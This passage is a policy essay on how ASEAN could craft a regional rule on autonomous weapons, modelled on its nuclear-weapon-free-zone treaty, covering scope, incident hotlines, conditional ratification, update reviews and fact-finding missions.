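A narrow scope would do the most to help a regional rule be kept. The nuclear treaty lets each member decide whether foreign ships and aircraft may visit, so governments that hosted the American navy could sign without turning it away. A rule on AI could similarly begin with autonomous weapons that target people and leave ships' defences for later. But such a rule would do nothing about the accidents most likely to happen at sea, and governments might treat the matter as settled. A fixed date for reviewing the scope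 would make it harder for them to do so, though a review could not force them to widen it.

Incident hotlines are cheap, and ASEAN's defence ministers already have a direct communications link they could build on. But callers need to trust each other when trust is lowest. In June 2025, as tension grew on the border, Thailand's prime minister telephoned Cambodia's former leader Hun Sen. A recording leaked, and a Thai court removed her from office over the call. After that, few politicians would speak frankly on such a line. It would be better to have duty officers make the calls using a set form. They could give a drone's position, say whether it was armed and confirm whether they could recall it, none of which would embarrass anyone if the conversation became public.

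Willing states could also commit to a rule before the others do. The nuclear treaty needed only seven ratifications to enter into force, and the Philippines ratified it in June 2001, more than four years after it took effect (Centre for International Law). In 2023 ASEAN similarly agreed to explore letting individual nuclear powers sign the treaty's protocol without waiting for all five. But all ten governments had signed the nuclear treaty at the outset, so this method saves time only on ratification, and agreeing on the text would take just as long.

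A regional rule would also fail if the states most likely to fight each other stayed out. A ban that bound only Brunei, Laos and Timor-Leste would not protect anyone on the Thai–Cambodian border, and Thailand would be reluctant to accept a ban if Cambodia had not. The drafters could let a government make its ratification conditional on a named neighbour's, so that both became bound on the same day. Neither would then have to give up the banned weapons alone, though each could wait indefinitely for the other to ratify.

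For imported weapons, members could promise to install no update that changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets until they have reviewed it. Suppliers would object that updates also repair security holes, and a navy that waited six months could leave its drones open to attack. Suppliers could avoid this delay by sending security repairs separately from changes to targeting. The buyer would still have to trust the supplier that a security repair left targeting unchanged, unless it repeated a short set of recognition tests after every update.

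Finally, ASEAN could borrow the nuclear treaty's fact-finding missions and its two-thirds vote. Members might never use them against one another, as the case of Myanmar in 2010 suggests, because requesting a mission amounts to publicly accusing a neighbour. If a mission started automatically whenever an autonomous weapon killed a civilian from another member state, no government would have to make that accusation. Defence ministries would resist letting foreigners examine their records, and some would deny that the weapon had been in autonomous mode. The rule would therefore have to cover any fatal strike by a weapon that has such a mode, even if its owner says the mode was off.
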